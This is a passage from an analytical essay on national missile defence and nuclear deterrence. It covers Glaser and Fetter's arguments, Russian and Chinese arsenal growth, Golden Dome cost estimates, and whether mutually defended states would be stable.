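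A defence that does not work is also dangerous if its owner believes in it. Glaser and Fetter point out that by deploying a system, the United States shows Russia that it thinks it can cope with at least simple countermeasures. Russia may then fear that Washington underestimates its ability to retaliate, and may build a larger force than it technically needs in order to correct the mistake. They also warn that American leaders with misplaced confidence in a defence might run risks abroad that they would otherwise avoid. If those risks led to war, the defence would not stop the retaliation.

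A rival must also consider how the defence could grow. Radars, satellites and command systems take years to build and test, while interceptors are comparatively quick to add, so a country with a small system has a head start on building a large one. Glaser and Fetter thought Russia could reasonably fear that the United States would connect its shorter-range naval interceptors to the national network. They proposed letting Russia keep spare warheads in storage to put on existing missiles if the defence suddenly grew.

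Schelling's last point therefore holds for a country with many more surviving weapons than it needs. It is much weaker for a country with few, because even a small chance that the defence works might leave that country unable to retaliate.

### Russia's thousands and China's twenty

The Clinton administration had planned to start with 100 interceptors in Alaska and expand to as many as 250 at two sites. Russia had more than 6,000 deployed strategic warheads. In treaty talks, the United States was proposing a limit of 2,500 and Russia a limit of 1,500. The planned defence looked trivial against such numbers. China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States. Each carried one warhead, and in peacetime China kept the missiles unfuelled and stored the warheads separately.

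But the interceptors would face only the weapons that an attack had missed. Russia kept most of its submarines in port and its mobile missiles in garrison, and Glaser and Fetter cited estimates that a surprise attack might leave it about 150 warheads. They thought such an attack extremely unlikely, but noted that the United States judged its own forces by how well they would survive one.

The number of interceptors fired at each warhead also matters. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, described the first 100 interceptors as designed to engage each warhead with four, so they could engage only 25 warheads. A cautious owner would count on needing four interceptors per warhead, while a worried rival might plan for the possibility that one is enough. The table shows how many warheads would face no interceptor under each assumption.

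| Warheads ready to fire | 100 interceptors, four per warhead | 250 interceptors, four per warhead | 250 interceptors, one per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1,500 with no first strike | 1,475 | 1,438 | 1,250 |
| Russia, 150 after a surprise attack | 125 | 88 | 0 |
| China, 200 (an American forecast for 2015) | 175 | 138 | 0 |
| China, 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 1,500 warheads ready, Russia could ignore the defence on any assumption. With 150, whether it could do so would depend on how well the interceptors work. Interceptors would engage all 20 of China's warheads even if there had been no first strike against them.

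Glaser and Fetter give a formula for the number of deployed warheads that one interceptor offsets:

warheads offset = chance that an interceptor destroys a warhead ÷ share of warheads that survive an attack and can be fired

If interceptors work 80 per cent of the time and half of Russia's warheads survive a first strike, each interceptor offsets 1.6 of the warheads Russia had before the strike, and 250 interceptors offset 400. If only 150 of 6,000 warheads survive, each interceptor offsets 32, and 250 would offset 8,000, more than Russia had. The vulnerability of Russian missiles therefore matters far more than the number of American interceptors. Glaser and Fetter wanted the United States to reduce the threat to those missiles, for example by fitting less powerful warheads to its own. They also suggested a treaty with a single ceiling for warheads and interceptors, so that the United States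 would give up a warhead for each interceptor it added.

Location can matter as much as size. Interceptors on ships near North Korea could hit its missiles while their engines were still burning, but could not reach missiles rising from deep inside Russia or China. Glaser and Fetter preferred such a system, partly because a rival could check the interceptors' reach on a map.

They were most worried that Russia would keep more missiles ready for immediate launch. In 1995 Russian radar operators had detected a Norwegian scientific rocket and raised an alarm serious enough to activate President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. A small defence would make an accidental attack more likely but offer little protection against it. A Russian government that wrongly believed it was under attack would probably fire thousands of warheads, and a rogue crew on a single submarine could fire between 48 and 200.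 Schelling described this danger from sensitive warning systems in 1958, and it arises even if Russia only thinks the defence might work.

Glaser and Fetter disagreed with Schelling about China. Interceptors would add nothing if a first strike were certain to destroy all 20 Chinese missiles, but an American president could not be sure of finding every one, and that doubt provided most of China's deterrent. If three missiles survived and the United States had no defence, it might lose three cities. If it fired four interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor independently had an 80 per cent chance of working, the chance of stopping all three warheads would be over 99 per cent. Decoys or a fault shared by the interceptors could greatly reduce that chance, but Chinese planners could not count on either.

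American intelligence agencies reportedly forecast in 2000 that China could have up to 200 long-range warheads by 2015 if it set out to overwhelm the defence. Glaser and Fetter expected China to want at least one warhead for every interceptor. China needed to land only a few, but it had to allow for losses in a first strike, a larger defence later and weapons it might hold in reserve. Glaser and Fetter thought the United States should say publicly that it accepted such a build-up as reasonable.

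They doubted that it would. Americans would be tempted to read the new missiles as proof of ambition, and Chinese leaders would find it hard to believe that 250 interceptors were meant for a country that did not yet have a missile able to reach the United States. By the reasoning about evidence set out earlier, a defence much larger than its stated purpose requires should raise a rival's suspicions more than one that matches it.

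### Bargaining with a small nuclear state

North Korea could not use its missiles to disarm the United States, so mutual fear of a first strike does not arise in the usual way. Glaser and Fetter thought a small nuclear state would gain by firing early only if it valued the damage for its own sake. They made exceptions for leaders about to lose everything in a war and for commanders with launch authority who thought an attack was coming.

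The missiles could still affect what the United States was willing to do. Schelling told Zakaria that other countries would increasingly use deterrence against the United States, and that a second Korean war would be much harder to fight if the North could hit American cities. Some supporters of missile defence said this was their main reason for wanting it. The New Republic's *Offensive Line* quoted a RAND study that called it "not simply a shield but an enabler of U.S. action".

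In his 2003 work on limited defence, Robert Powell treats such a confrontation as brinkmanship, in which each side tries to outlast the other while the risk of nuclear attack grows. In a simplified calculation, if the United States would lose 10 units by backing down and 100 in a nuclear attack, it should stand firm as long as the risk of attack is below 10 per cent. If a defence halves the expected damage to 50, the United States can stand firm until the risk reaches 20 per cent.

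A small state that understands this has more reason to give way early, and then the demand and the danger disappear. If it doesn't give way, the crisis can go on until an attack is twice as likely as before. At that point the expected loss is 10 with or without the defence, because the owner has used the whole benefit of the defence to strengthen its bargaining position. Whether Americans would be safer depends on how often the other side gives way.

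Glaser and Fetter expected less to change, arguing that American leaders would not risk a city on an untested defence to protect interests that were not vital, especially since an enemy could smuggle in a bomb instead. If they were right, the defence would save lives in an attack but do little to embolden anyone. It is hard for a government to claim that its defence will give it more freedom to act while also reassuring others about how it will use that freedom.

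### What Russia and China built

On 13 December 2001 Bush gave the six months' notice needed to leave the ABM Treaty. As The New York Review of Books recounted, he said the United States needed protection from missiles launched by terrorists or a rogue state. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend its territory against long-range missiles, fewer than half the number in Clinton's first stage.

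Russia responded to the withdrawal by abandoning START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. It tested a new long-range missile in May 2007, while the United States was planning to put parts of its defence in Poland and the Czech Republic. *The Paradox of Missile Defense* (2007), an opinion column in Common Dreams, quoted a headline that the missile was meant "to pierce US shield" and argued that the Kremlin had reacted exactly as McNamara would have predicted.

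In March 2018 President Putin presented several weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They included a heavy missile that could approach over the South Pole, a gliding warhead, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone.

Russia built the kind of weapons McNamara predicted, but not the number. The United States and Russia agreed in 2002 and again in 2010 to cut their deployed strategic warheads, and the second agreement set a limit of 1,550 each. They made these cuts while the American interceptors were in place. Schelling had asked Zakaria how anyone could call it an arms race if both sides kept reducing, and for well over a decade the reductions supported his view.

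Putin also had reasons to describe the new weapons as a response to American policy, although the gliding warhead began as a Soviet design. A weapon forced on Russia from outside is easier to justify than one its own industry wanted. Some of these weapons are less alarming by Schelling's standard than they sound. An underwater drone that crosses an ocean to attack a port would arrive far too late to destroy missiles in their silos. It is useful for little besides retaliation, so it is close to what Schelling called a "profoundly defensive" weapon.

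China's arsenal grew slowly at first and was still well short of 200 long-range warheads in 2015. It then grew very fast, from a little over 200 warheads of all ranges in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, according to US Defense Department estimates. In 2021, researchers studying satellite photographs found that China was digging about 300 new missile silos in its northern deserts.

The reasons for China's nuclear expansion are disputed. Chinese officials say their country keeps only the forces its security requires and will never use nuclear weapons first. On that account, the expansion protects China's ability to retaliate, which American interceptors, accurate missiles and better sensors had put in doubt. Others suspect China wants a force large enough to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, or one that matches its view of itself as a great power.

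The timing suggests that American missile defence was not the only reason for China's expansion. The interceptors had been in Alaska since 2004, and at four per warhead all 44 could engage only 11 warheads, which China could have overwhelmed with a much smaller expansion. President Trump announced Golden Dome, a larger defence, in 2025, years after the silos appeared. But Chinese planners who allowed for a first strike and a sudden enlargement of the defence might have wanted hundreds of warheads anyway, and Golden Dome now makes such an enlargement seem more plausible. China would also want more warheads whether it aimed to protect its ability to retaliate or to deter intervention over Taiwan, so we cannot tell from the number of warheads which aim drove the expansion.

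### Golden Dome

Trump ordered Golden Dome on 27 January 2025, under the name "Iron Dome for America". According to the Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026), it is meant to defend the entire country, including Alaska and Hawaii, against ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles. The Trump administration has indicated that, unlike the Bush administration, it intends to defend against Russia and China too.

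The order pairs defence with attack more openly than earlier American plans did. It calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch as well as after, and it commits the United States to keeping its own retaliatory force secure. By Schelling's argument, an adversary could see this combination as preparation for a first strike.

Nobody outside the government knows how large the system will be, because the Pentagon has not published its design. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, therefore designed one to meet the order's aims. Its report, *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), put the price at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, says that it will cost $185 billion. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes him telling lawmakers that outside groups "just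 take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out". The budget office had already said that his figure seems to cover a shorter period and may leave out interceptors that the armed services would buy from their own budgets. He may also be planning a much smaller defence.

According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, most of the money in the budget office's design would go to interceptors in orbit. They have three to five minutes to hit a missile while its engines are burning. Most of them are out of range at any moment, so keeping 20 within range, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles, would take 7,800 in orbit. Air resistance brings each one down after about five years, so the United States would have to launch nearly 1,600 replacements a year, or roughly 30,000 satellites over two decades.

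This layer alone would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once. A rival could add an eleventh missile for a tiny fraction of that. Missiles that burn out faster leave even less time to intercept them, so more interceptors are needed. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, cites an American Physical Society panel's estimate that a modern solid-fuelled missile might require at least 1,600 interceptors.

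The budget office concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm its imagined defence with the forces they already have, though they might build more missiles to be sure. That conclusion applies to a large attack with many missiles in the air together, not to retaliation weakened by a first strike. The limit of ten applies to missiles launched at the same time from the same area. The same 7,800 could engage many more if the surviving missiles were launched a few at a time from scattered places, the case that Fetter studied. A defence of this size could therefore have almost no effect on a Russian first strike but still matter against weakened Chinese retaliation.

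The United States cannot aim a constellation of missile-defence satellites at North Korea alone. The satellites circle the whole globe within a band of latitudes, and China's new silos lie at about the same latitude as North Korea, so satellites that cover one also cover the other. Glaser and Fetter thought that ships stationed off the Korean coast could reassure China, but satellites cannot provide that reassurance.

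The system remains far from this size. The first two large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). One took place in June at White Sands in New Mexico. *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (Mullick, 2026) reports that the two companies have completed ground tests for the space-based part. A new ground-based interceptor passed two tests after motor problems had delayed it by 18 months, according to Novelly's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026). The Space Force hopes to demonstrate an interceptor in orbit by 2028.

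Building the command network first makes engineering sense, but Glaser and Fetter thought this order would worry a rival because the network lets a small defence grow quickly. Interceptors in orbit are less worrying in this respect, because a constellation that needs 1,600 launches a year just to stay the same size is hard to enlarge quickly and would soon disappear if funding stopped.

Funding for Golden Dome may well stop. At a Senate hearing on 29 September 2026, Senator Angus King said nationwide coverage appeared to be "not in the cards" and asked who would be protected and who would not (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). Congress has paid for the programme entirely through special budget bills that the Republican majority can pass alone. These provided $24.4 billion in 2025, and the administration asked for $17.5 billion more in 2026. The budget office's design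 would cost about $60 billion a year.

Russia and China objected long before any hardware existed. In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, called the project deeply destabilising and said that it ignored the connection between offensive and defensive weapons, a complaint Andropov had made about Reagan's plan. Two weeks later a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that the system had a strongly offensive character and would turn space into a battlefield, and she urged the United States to abandon it. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was milder that day, calling the defence a sovereign matter for the United States and saying that events would require the two countries to resume talks on strategic stability. Governments choose such words for effect, and Russia had reasons that month to stay on good terms with Trump. But the difference is also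 consistent with the sizes of the two arsenals, since Russia has far more warheads to spare than China.

China has been working on something similar. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) reported in December that a Chinese satellite had fired a weapon at a missile launched from Earth in October 2026. It is unclear whether the test succeeded. LeoLabs, which tracks satellites, saw slight anomalies in the satellite's behaviour on 27 October, but not enough to confirm the report. The weapon could perhaps also attack other satellites, including the interceptors of an American defence.

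Each side can now cite the other's weapons to justify its own. In February 2026 the head of the Space Force, General Chance Saltzman, justified American interceptors by saying that adversaries had already put interceptors in space. His office later explained that he meant anti-satellite weapons, such as missiles fired from the ground and a Chinese spacecraft with a grappling arm. These weapons threaten American satellites but cannot stop an American missile. Treating the two as the same makes the American interceptors, which are a new kind of weapon, look like a response to a kind that already exists.

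### Better software and hidden improvements

Artificial intelligence might make a defence more effective without adding any interceptors. In articles on AI and nuclear deterrence published in 2025 and 2026, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani write that AI might help a state defeat retaliation by improving missile defence, finding hidden missiles and submarines, or disrupting the systems that carry the order to fire. They doubt that missile defence would succeed, partly because a large defence is visible and takes years to build, which gives rivals time to respond with more missiles or better decoys.

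That is convincing about satellites, which any country with a good telescope can count, but less so about software. In Glaser and Fetter's formula, raising the chance that an interceptor works from 20 to 80 per cent has the same effect as building four times as many interceptors. If better software achieved this, a rival would see nothing new in the sky. The improvement would still be worth little with only a few dozen interceptors. Software also cannot tell a warhead from a decoy if the sensors detect no difference between them, and an attacker tries to ensure this by hiding the warhead in one of many identical balloons.

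## The case for defending populations, and whether two defended states would be safe

The case against missile defence concerns how likely war is, but Donald Brennan, a mathematician at the Hudson Institute, thought a government should also count how many of its people would survive one. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1969 that the United States had once had good reason to rely on deterrence, because it could not defend itself. Some Americans had since reversed this reasoning and believed that the country could not defend itself because it had to deter. Brennan called this "the non sequitur of the decade", in a passage that *Vulnerability is No Virtue and Defense is No Vice* (Costlow, 2022) quotes with approval.

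Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972), in *Alternatives to Assured Destruction*, a report for the Pentagon, repeat the figures that Brennan's article took from McNamara. Without a missile defence, 120 million Americans would die in some possible wars of the mid-1970s. A defence costing $10 billion to $20 billion would reduce this to between 10 and 40 million. At the lower end, about 90 per cent of the population would survive, and Brennan thought the economy might recover within five to ten years.

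On these figures, a defence reduces the expected number of deaths unless it makes war at least three times as likely (120 ÷ 40), or twelve times if it works as well as Brennan hoped (120 ÷ 10). But the estimates assume that the Soviet Union would attack with the same forces whether or not the United States had a defence, and McNamara expected the Soviet Union to add missiles. If it added enough to kill 120 million people despite the defence, the defence would save nobody, and any increase in the chance of war would raise the expected number of deaths.

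McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, replied to such arguments that real leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder, and ten bombs on ten cities as "a disaster beyond history". He meant that limiting the damage was hardly worth the effort. But if he was right about what deters leaders, a defence that let ten bombs through would save most of the population and still leave deterrence intact.

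Brennan also had a moral objection to relying on retaliation. He imagined each superpower letting the other plant nuclear mines under its cities. This would work much like the existing arrangement, and he thought most citizens would revolt at the idea that planting the mines was a sensible way to defend them. Schelling compared the same situation to an exchange of hostages, but Brennan thought a government should look for a way out of it.

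Brennan accepted that retaliation deters, but he denied that peace must rest on each side's power to destroy the other's society. He and his co-authors thought the United States should always be able to do about as much damage to the Soviet Union as it might suffer itself. Boylan and colleagues also denied that a rival must respond to a defence by arming, arguing that governments arm in response to political hostility. Canada had not built weapons to match American ones, and Britain had not raised its defence spending because France had nuclear weapons. But these are examples of friendly countries, and they give little reason to expect restraint from a hostile Soviet Union.

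### Kahn's case for arms control through defence

Brennan's colleague Herman Kahn thought defences could make disarmament safer. Kahn (1983) explains in *Arms Control Through Defense* that he developed the idea in 1963 and reissued it after Reagan's speech twenty years later. He imagined each superpower with 100 missiles and elaborate interceptors and shelters. If one secretly kept 200 missiles, the other would not be in much greater danger.

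If each defence stops 90 per cent of any attack, a country that cheats by building 200 missiles instead of 100 can land 20 instead of 10. Without defences it could land 200 instead of 100, so the defences reduce the gain from cheating from 100 extra hits to 10. This holds only if the defence has enough interceptors for the larger attack. If it has just 100, each with a 90 per cent chance of stopping one missile, an attack by 100 missiles lands 10 and an attack by 200 lands 110.

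Kahn argued that a good defence need not remove a rival's power to retaliate. He thought the prospect of severe damage to perhaps five or ten cities, and worse if the defences failed, would be enough to deter an attack. Even a government that could shelter every citizen would not want to lose the buildings of its great cities. He also argued that an adversary would not have to prepare for the worst, since a defended country could tolerate being wrong about what its rival was hiding.

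He expected defences to discourage smaller countries from competing too, because a modest missile force could not threaten a well-protected superpower. But a small nuclear power could then lose its ability to retaliate against either superpower, while both could still destroy it.

Like Brennan, the physicist Freeman Dyson rejected the idea that peace must always rest on retaliation. In *Weapons and Hope* (1984), he favoured a policy of "live and let live", in which a country prefers protecting itself to destroying its enemy, and hoped that non-nuclear defences would gradually replace nuclear weapons. He had earlier remarked, according to Boylan and colleagues, that missile defence is very good at protecting cities that nobody attacks. If an attacker with 100 missiles has to send five at each city to be confident of destroying it, it can attack only 20 cities, and the defence has protected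 the others without firing at anything. This effect doesn't protect the 20 cities, and an enemy that bought 400 more missiles could attack 100.

### Opponents who accept more risk

More recent supporters of missile defence doubt that all governments fear nuclear war equally. Payne (2022) argues in *Deterrence Via Mutual Vulnerability?* that Russia and China might threaten a small nuclear strike to keep the United States from defending an ally. They would expect American leaders to back down because the territory at stake matters more to Russia or China than to the United States. Payne, a former Pentagon official, thinks Russian threats have already limited Western help to Ukraine.

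A defence could make a small strike harder to threaten. If it could stop any attack of up to 20 warheads, an enemy that wanted to destroy one port would have to fire more than 20. That would no longer be a limited threat, and the United States might treat the attack as the start of an all-out war. Costlow calls this raising the "entry price" of an attack. He adds that an attacker would have to fear both a failed attack and US retaliation for it.

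Payne accepts that retaliation deters large attacks but denies that it reliably deters small ones. He also denies that a defence against small attacks removes a large nuclear power's ability to retaliate. If Russia or China built more missiles in response to such a defence, he says, they could launch a larger attack but would not regain the ability to threaten a small one.

Payne considers limited nuclear threats a departure from the Cold War, but Schelling recommended one over Berlin in 1961, and his theory can account for an opponent who makes them. It is harder to build a defence that stops small attacks but wouldn't also stop retaliation from a force weakened by a first strike. A defence able to stop twenty warheads would stop only a limited attack from Russia, but it could once have stopped China's whole long-range force. Payne's distinction between the two kinds of defence has become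 more convincing for China as its arsenal has grown.

Costlow mainly argues that a frightened adversary need not strike early or prepare to. He says that attacking the United States would turn a possible disaster into an almost certain one, and cites Bismarck's description of preventive war as suicide for fear of death. The Soviet Union faced an American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and American superiority into the early 1960s, and China has always been weaker than the United States, yet neither attacked.

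This record is less reassuring than it looks. Before 1949 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, so it had none to lose by waiting. In 1962, partly because its nuclear forces were still far weaker than those of the United States, it secretly sent missiles to Cuba. It did not strike first, but it helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

Costlow also doubts that a defence would tempt American leaders to attack, because they could not be sure that it would work in a real war or that the enemy would not surprise them. An attack on North Korea might kill millions of people in South Korea and Japan even if no missile reached America. After using much of its arsenal against Russia, the United States would still have to deter China. These are good reasons for caution, but they reassure an adversary only if it believes that American leaders will always be persuaded by them.

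Costlow thinks defence also gives a state freedom to act. Britain declined to fight for Czechoslovakia in 1938 partly because it feared German bombers. Germany could send more troops into Poland in 1939 because the line of forts that Jervis mentioned protected its western border. But the German example supports the critics at least as well, since the forts made it easier for Germany to invade.

### If both sides have near-perfect defences

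The case against missile defence is most doubtful when both sides have defences that stop almost everything. A perfect defence on one side leaves the other helpless, but if both have one, neither can destroy the other with missiles, whoever fires first. Each could wait through a false alarm, and a missile launched by accident or by a mad commander would probably do no harm.

An opponent of missile defence told Brennan or one of his co-authors in a debate that an invincible shield would be a catastrophe, because American generals would then press all the buttons and devastate Russia and China. If Russia and China had shields too, an American attack would achieve nothing. None of the three countries could retaliate, but none would need to, so peace between them would no longer depend on the threat of retaliation.

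The usual tests of stability don't show whether this would be better than mutual vulnerability. According to a paper held by the Reagan Library (2025), many analysts assumed that deterrence was secure if both sides would suffer roughly equal damage, and even strong supporters of Reagan's initiative used this test. Two undefended countries pass it, and so do two perfectly defended ones. Kent and Thaler's index also gave high scores to both arrangements, although the two differ in what happens when something goes wrong.

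### Glaser's objection to good defences

In "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad" (*International Security*, 1984), Charles Glaser accepted that perfect defences on both sides would prevent nuclear destruction while they lasted, but argued that the situation would be fragile. If two undefended countries have 1,000 warheads each and one adds ten, nothing important changes. But if both have perfect defences and one finds a way to get ten warheads through, it can destroy ten cities while the other can destroy none.

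The same is true of small failures in the defence. A defence that stops 99 per cent of 1,000 warheads lets 10 through, and losing one percentage point of effectiveness doubles that to 20. A defence that stops only 20 per cent lets 800 through, and losing a point raises this to 810, which hardly matters.

An enemy could also go round the defence with bombers, cruise missiles or a smuggled bomb. An appendix published by the Federation of American Scientists (1997) concedes that a truly dominant defence, which no enemy could overcome or bypass, would be "another matter entirely". But the appendix warns that a defence that appears perfect might fail catastrophically against an intelligent opponent.

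Since a small advantage would matter so much, both countries would look hard for one, and each would suspect the other of having found it. Glaser thought this would make cooperation hard to sustain. Under mutual vulnerability they have less to compete for, because each can restore its ability to retaliate fairly cheaply. *Variable MADness* quotes his later judgement that "competition will not be intense" in that case.

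Glaser's remaining concern was that two protected superpowers might be less careful to avoid a conventional war, since fear of nuclear war had discouraged them from fighting each other at all. America's European allies would still have faced the Soviet army and short-range missiles, which are harder to intercept. According to a document published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), supporters of Reagan's initiative told the allies that the American commitment to Europe would not change and that the allies would be consulted closely.

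Boylan and colleagues had gone further, arguing that a protected United States would be more willing to risk nuclear war for its allies. That argument works only if the Soviet Union has no comparable defence, because an American threat to fire nuclear missiles at a country that could stop them would not protect anyone.

Kahn had admitted much of this in 1963. With few missiles on each side, he wrote, doubling the effectiveness of attack or defence would double or halve the threat, so both countries would keep doing research. Once they had far fewer than 50 to 100 missiles, the balance of conventional forces would become important. Alliances might also weaken. But he did not want war to become unthinkable, and preferred what he called a "multistable" balance, in which neither side would launch a surprise attack but both would still fear that a serious provocation could lead to war.

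Kahn and Glaser therefore agreed on many of the dangers but differed over how much they mattered. In his 1990 book *Analyzing Strategic Nuclear Policy*, Glaser compared mutual vulnerability with mutual perfect defence, American superiority and disarmament, and concluded that the United States should give up trying to limit damage in an all-out war. Mutual vulnerability is hard to upset, but if it failed, most of both populations could die. Under mutual defence, which is easier to upset, a side that noticed the other's breakthrough early might lose its advantage without losing its cities. Which is better depends on how often breakthroughs would happen and how quickly the other side could respond, and nobody has experience of either.

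### The country that finishes second

Even if two defended countries would be safe, they would first have to make the transition to defence. Anna (1985), in *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense*, a paper favourable to missile defence, ranks this transition among the most challenging aspects of such a defence.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that countries A and B have 800 missiles each and that a first strike by either would leave the other with 300. Each adds 200 interceptors a year until it has 800, but B starts two years after A. For simplicity, every interceptor protects cities and stops one missile. The table shows how many missiles would land on each country if its enemy fired all 800, and how many if its enemy could only retaliate with its remaining 300.

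| Year | Interceptors (A / B) | Landing on A: full attack | Landing on A: retaliation | Landing on B: full attack | Landing on B: retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 / 0 | 600 | 100 | 800 | 300 |
| 2 | 400 / 0 | 400 | 0 | 800 | 300 |
| 3 | 600 / 200 | 200 | 0 | 600 | 100 |
| 4 | 800 / 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 5 | 800 / 600 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 6 | 800 / 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the second year, A could strike first and stop all of B's remaining missiles. By the fourth, B could not hit A even with a full attack, though A could still hit B. B therefore has only the first three years to achieve anything with its missiles, and its position gets worse each year. B may know that both countries would be safe in the sixth year and still fear that A will not let it get that far.

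A preventive attack by B would still be almost suicidal, but B could also act early by building more missiles, destroying A's satellites before the system is complete, or using a crisis to demand that A stop. Costlow expects a threatened country to prefer negotiation, as the Soviet Union did. Negotiation seems the most likely outcome, but B's bargaining position would be strongest at the start, so it would have little reason to wait.

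### Cutting missiles first

If A and B had only 100 missiles each, they would need 100 interceptors instead of 800, and the transition could be much shorter. But deep cuts make a small defence more powerful. If a first strike destroyed the same proportion of missiles as in the example, about 37 of the 100 would survive. Even the 44 interceptors that the United States had in 2017 could in principle engage them all. Fetter warned that a limited defence might therefore hinder or even reverse reductions in nuclear weapons.

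Cheating would also matter more with smaller forces. The National Interest's *Why More MAD But No MAS?* points out that a country hiding 25 missiles or bombers with 50 weapons would gain nothing if each side had 700 such delivery systems, but could do at least 50 per cent more damage than its rival if each had 100 or fewer. In the Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, Kahn added that very small forces would be less intimidating and probably more vulnerable, so wars that are now implausible could become plausible.

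Supporters of missile defence usually want to build it before making deep cuts in offensive forces. Brennan thought the Soviet Union would not accept the inspection needed to cut those forces until a war would kill no more than about 20 million people on each side. He thought defences could limit deaths to a similar level without such inspection, and make later cuts easier. A Heritage Foundation paper written before Reagan's first meeting with Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, said that no conceivable Soviet offer to reduce missiles would justify giving up SDI.

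Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to President Kennedy and a firm opponent of missile defence, conceded that it might be good if both sides froze their offensive forces and built only defences. But he did not expect the freeze to last, because as defences improved, people would argue that the existing missiles could no longer guarantee deterrence and call for more. Boylan and colleagues answered that nobody had tried such an arrangement, so Wiesner's prediction might be self-fulfilling.

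### Sharing the technology

If A gave its technology to B, B would not have to finish second. Supporters of Reagan's initiative suggested this, and Reagan himself offered it to Gorbachev at Reykjavik. Gorbachev did not take the offer seriously, observing that the United States would not even share dairy equipment.

He had reasons for doubt besides trade policy. To build a copy, the Soviet Union would have had to learn how the defence worked, which would have helped it find ways to defeat the original. The United States would have been tempted to withhold its best methods, and the Soviet Union might have suspected a hidden weakness in what it received. Both problems are worse for near-perfect defences, because a single weakness can make them fail.

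Joint operation might help, since each side could watch what the other was doing. In June 1992 President George H. W. Bush and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed to explore a shared global defence, but no such system followed. Fetter also pointed out that two countries that did not fear each other could guard against accidental launches more cheaply and reliably by sharing warnings of attack or fitting missiles with devices to destroy them in flight. Supporters can reply that these measures would not protect either country from a third.

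### Building in step

A and B could instead agree to add interceptors at the same rate. In the SDI discussion *Star Wars* (1986), John Pike, who opposed the programme, said that the side that struck first could greatly limit the retaliation. The critic Lionel Abel then asked why leaky defences on both sides should be dangerous if they were equal.

The figures in the table support Pike. When both countries have 400 interceptors, each would suffer 400 hits from a full attack and none from retaliation. Building in step therefore removes B's fear of finishing second, but it gives both countries a strong reason to strike first in a crisis.

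*Why More MAD But No MAS?* accepts that the Soviet Union was right to fear a one-sided American shield, and proposes that the two countries introduce defences cooperatively while reducing missiles. This would shorten the dangerous period but not remove it. Suppose each country starts with 800 missiles and scraps one for every interceptor it adds. Both are safe once they have 400 missiles and 400 interceptors each. Halfway there, with 600 missiles and 200 interceptors each, a country would suffer 400 hits from a full attack. If it struck first and still destroyed five-eighths of the other's missiles, it would suffer only 25 hits from retaliation.

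The danger disappears if a first strike can't destroy many missiles, as when both countries keep theirs on hidden submarines. The number of missiles landing on each country would then be the same whoever fired first, at every stage of the transition. Kent and DeValk calculated that the United States could reach Reagan's goal without a period in which either side had a great incentive to strike, provided the defences themselves were highly survivable. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* attributes crisis instability to the absence of defences, because unprotected land-based missiles are vulnerable. Schelling would have agreed that vulnerable missiles cause instability, and would have protected them before the cities.

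The two governments would still have to agree on what counted as equal progress, although neither could be sure how well its own interceptors would work, let alone the other's. *Why More MAD But No MAS?* acknowledges that the plan would require unprecedented cooperation. Critics may reasonably ask why governments that could cooperate so closely would still need the defences. Kahn answered that having defences would let them cooperate, because a country that can survive being cheated needs less trust to sign an agreement.
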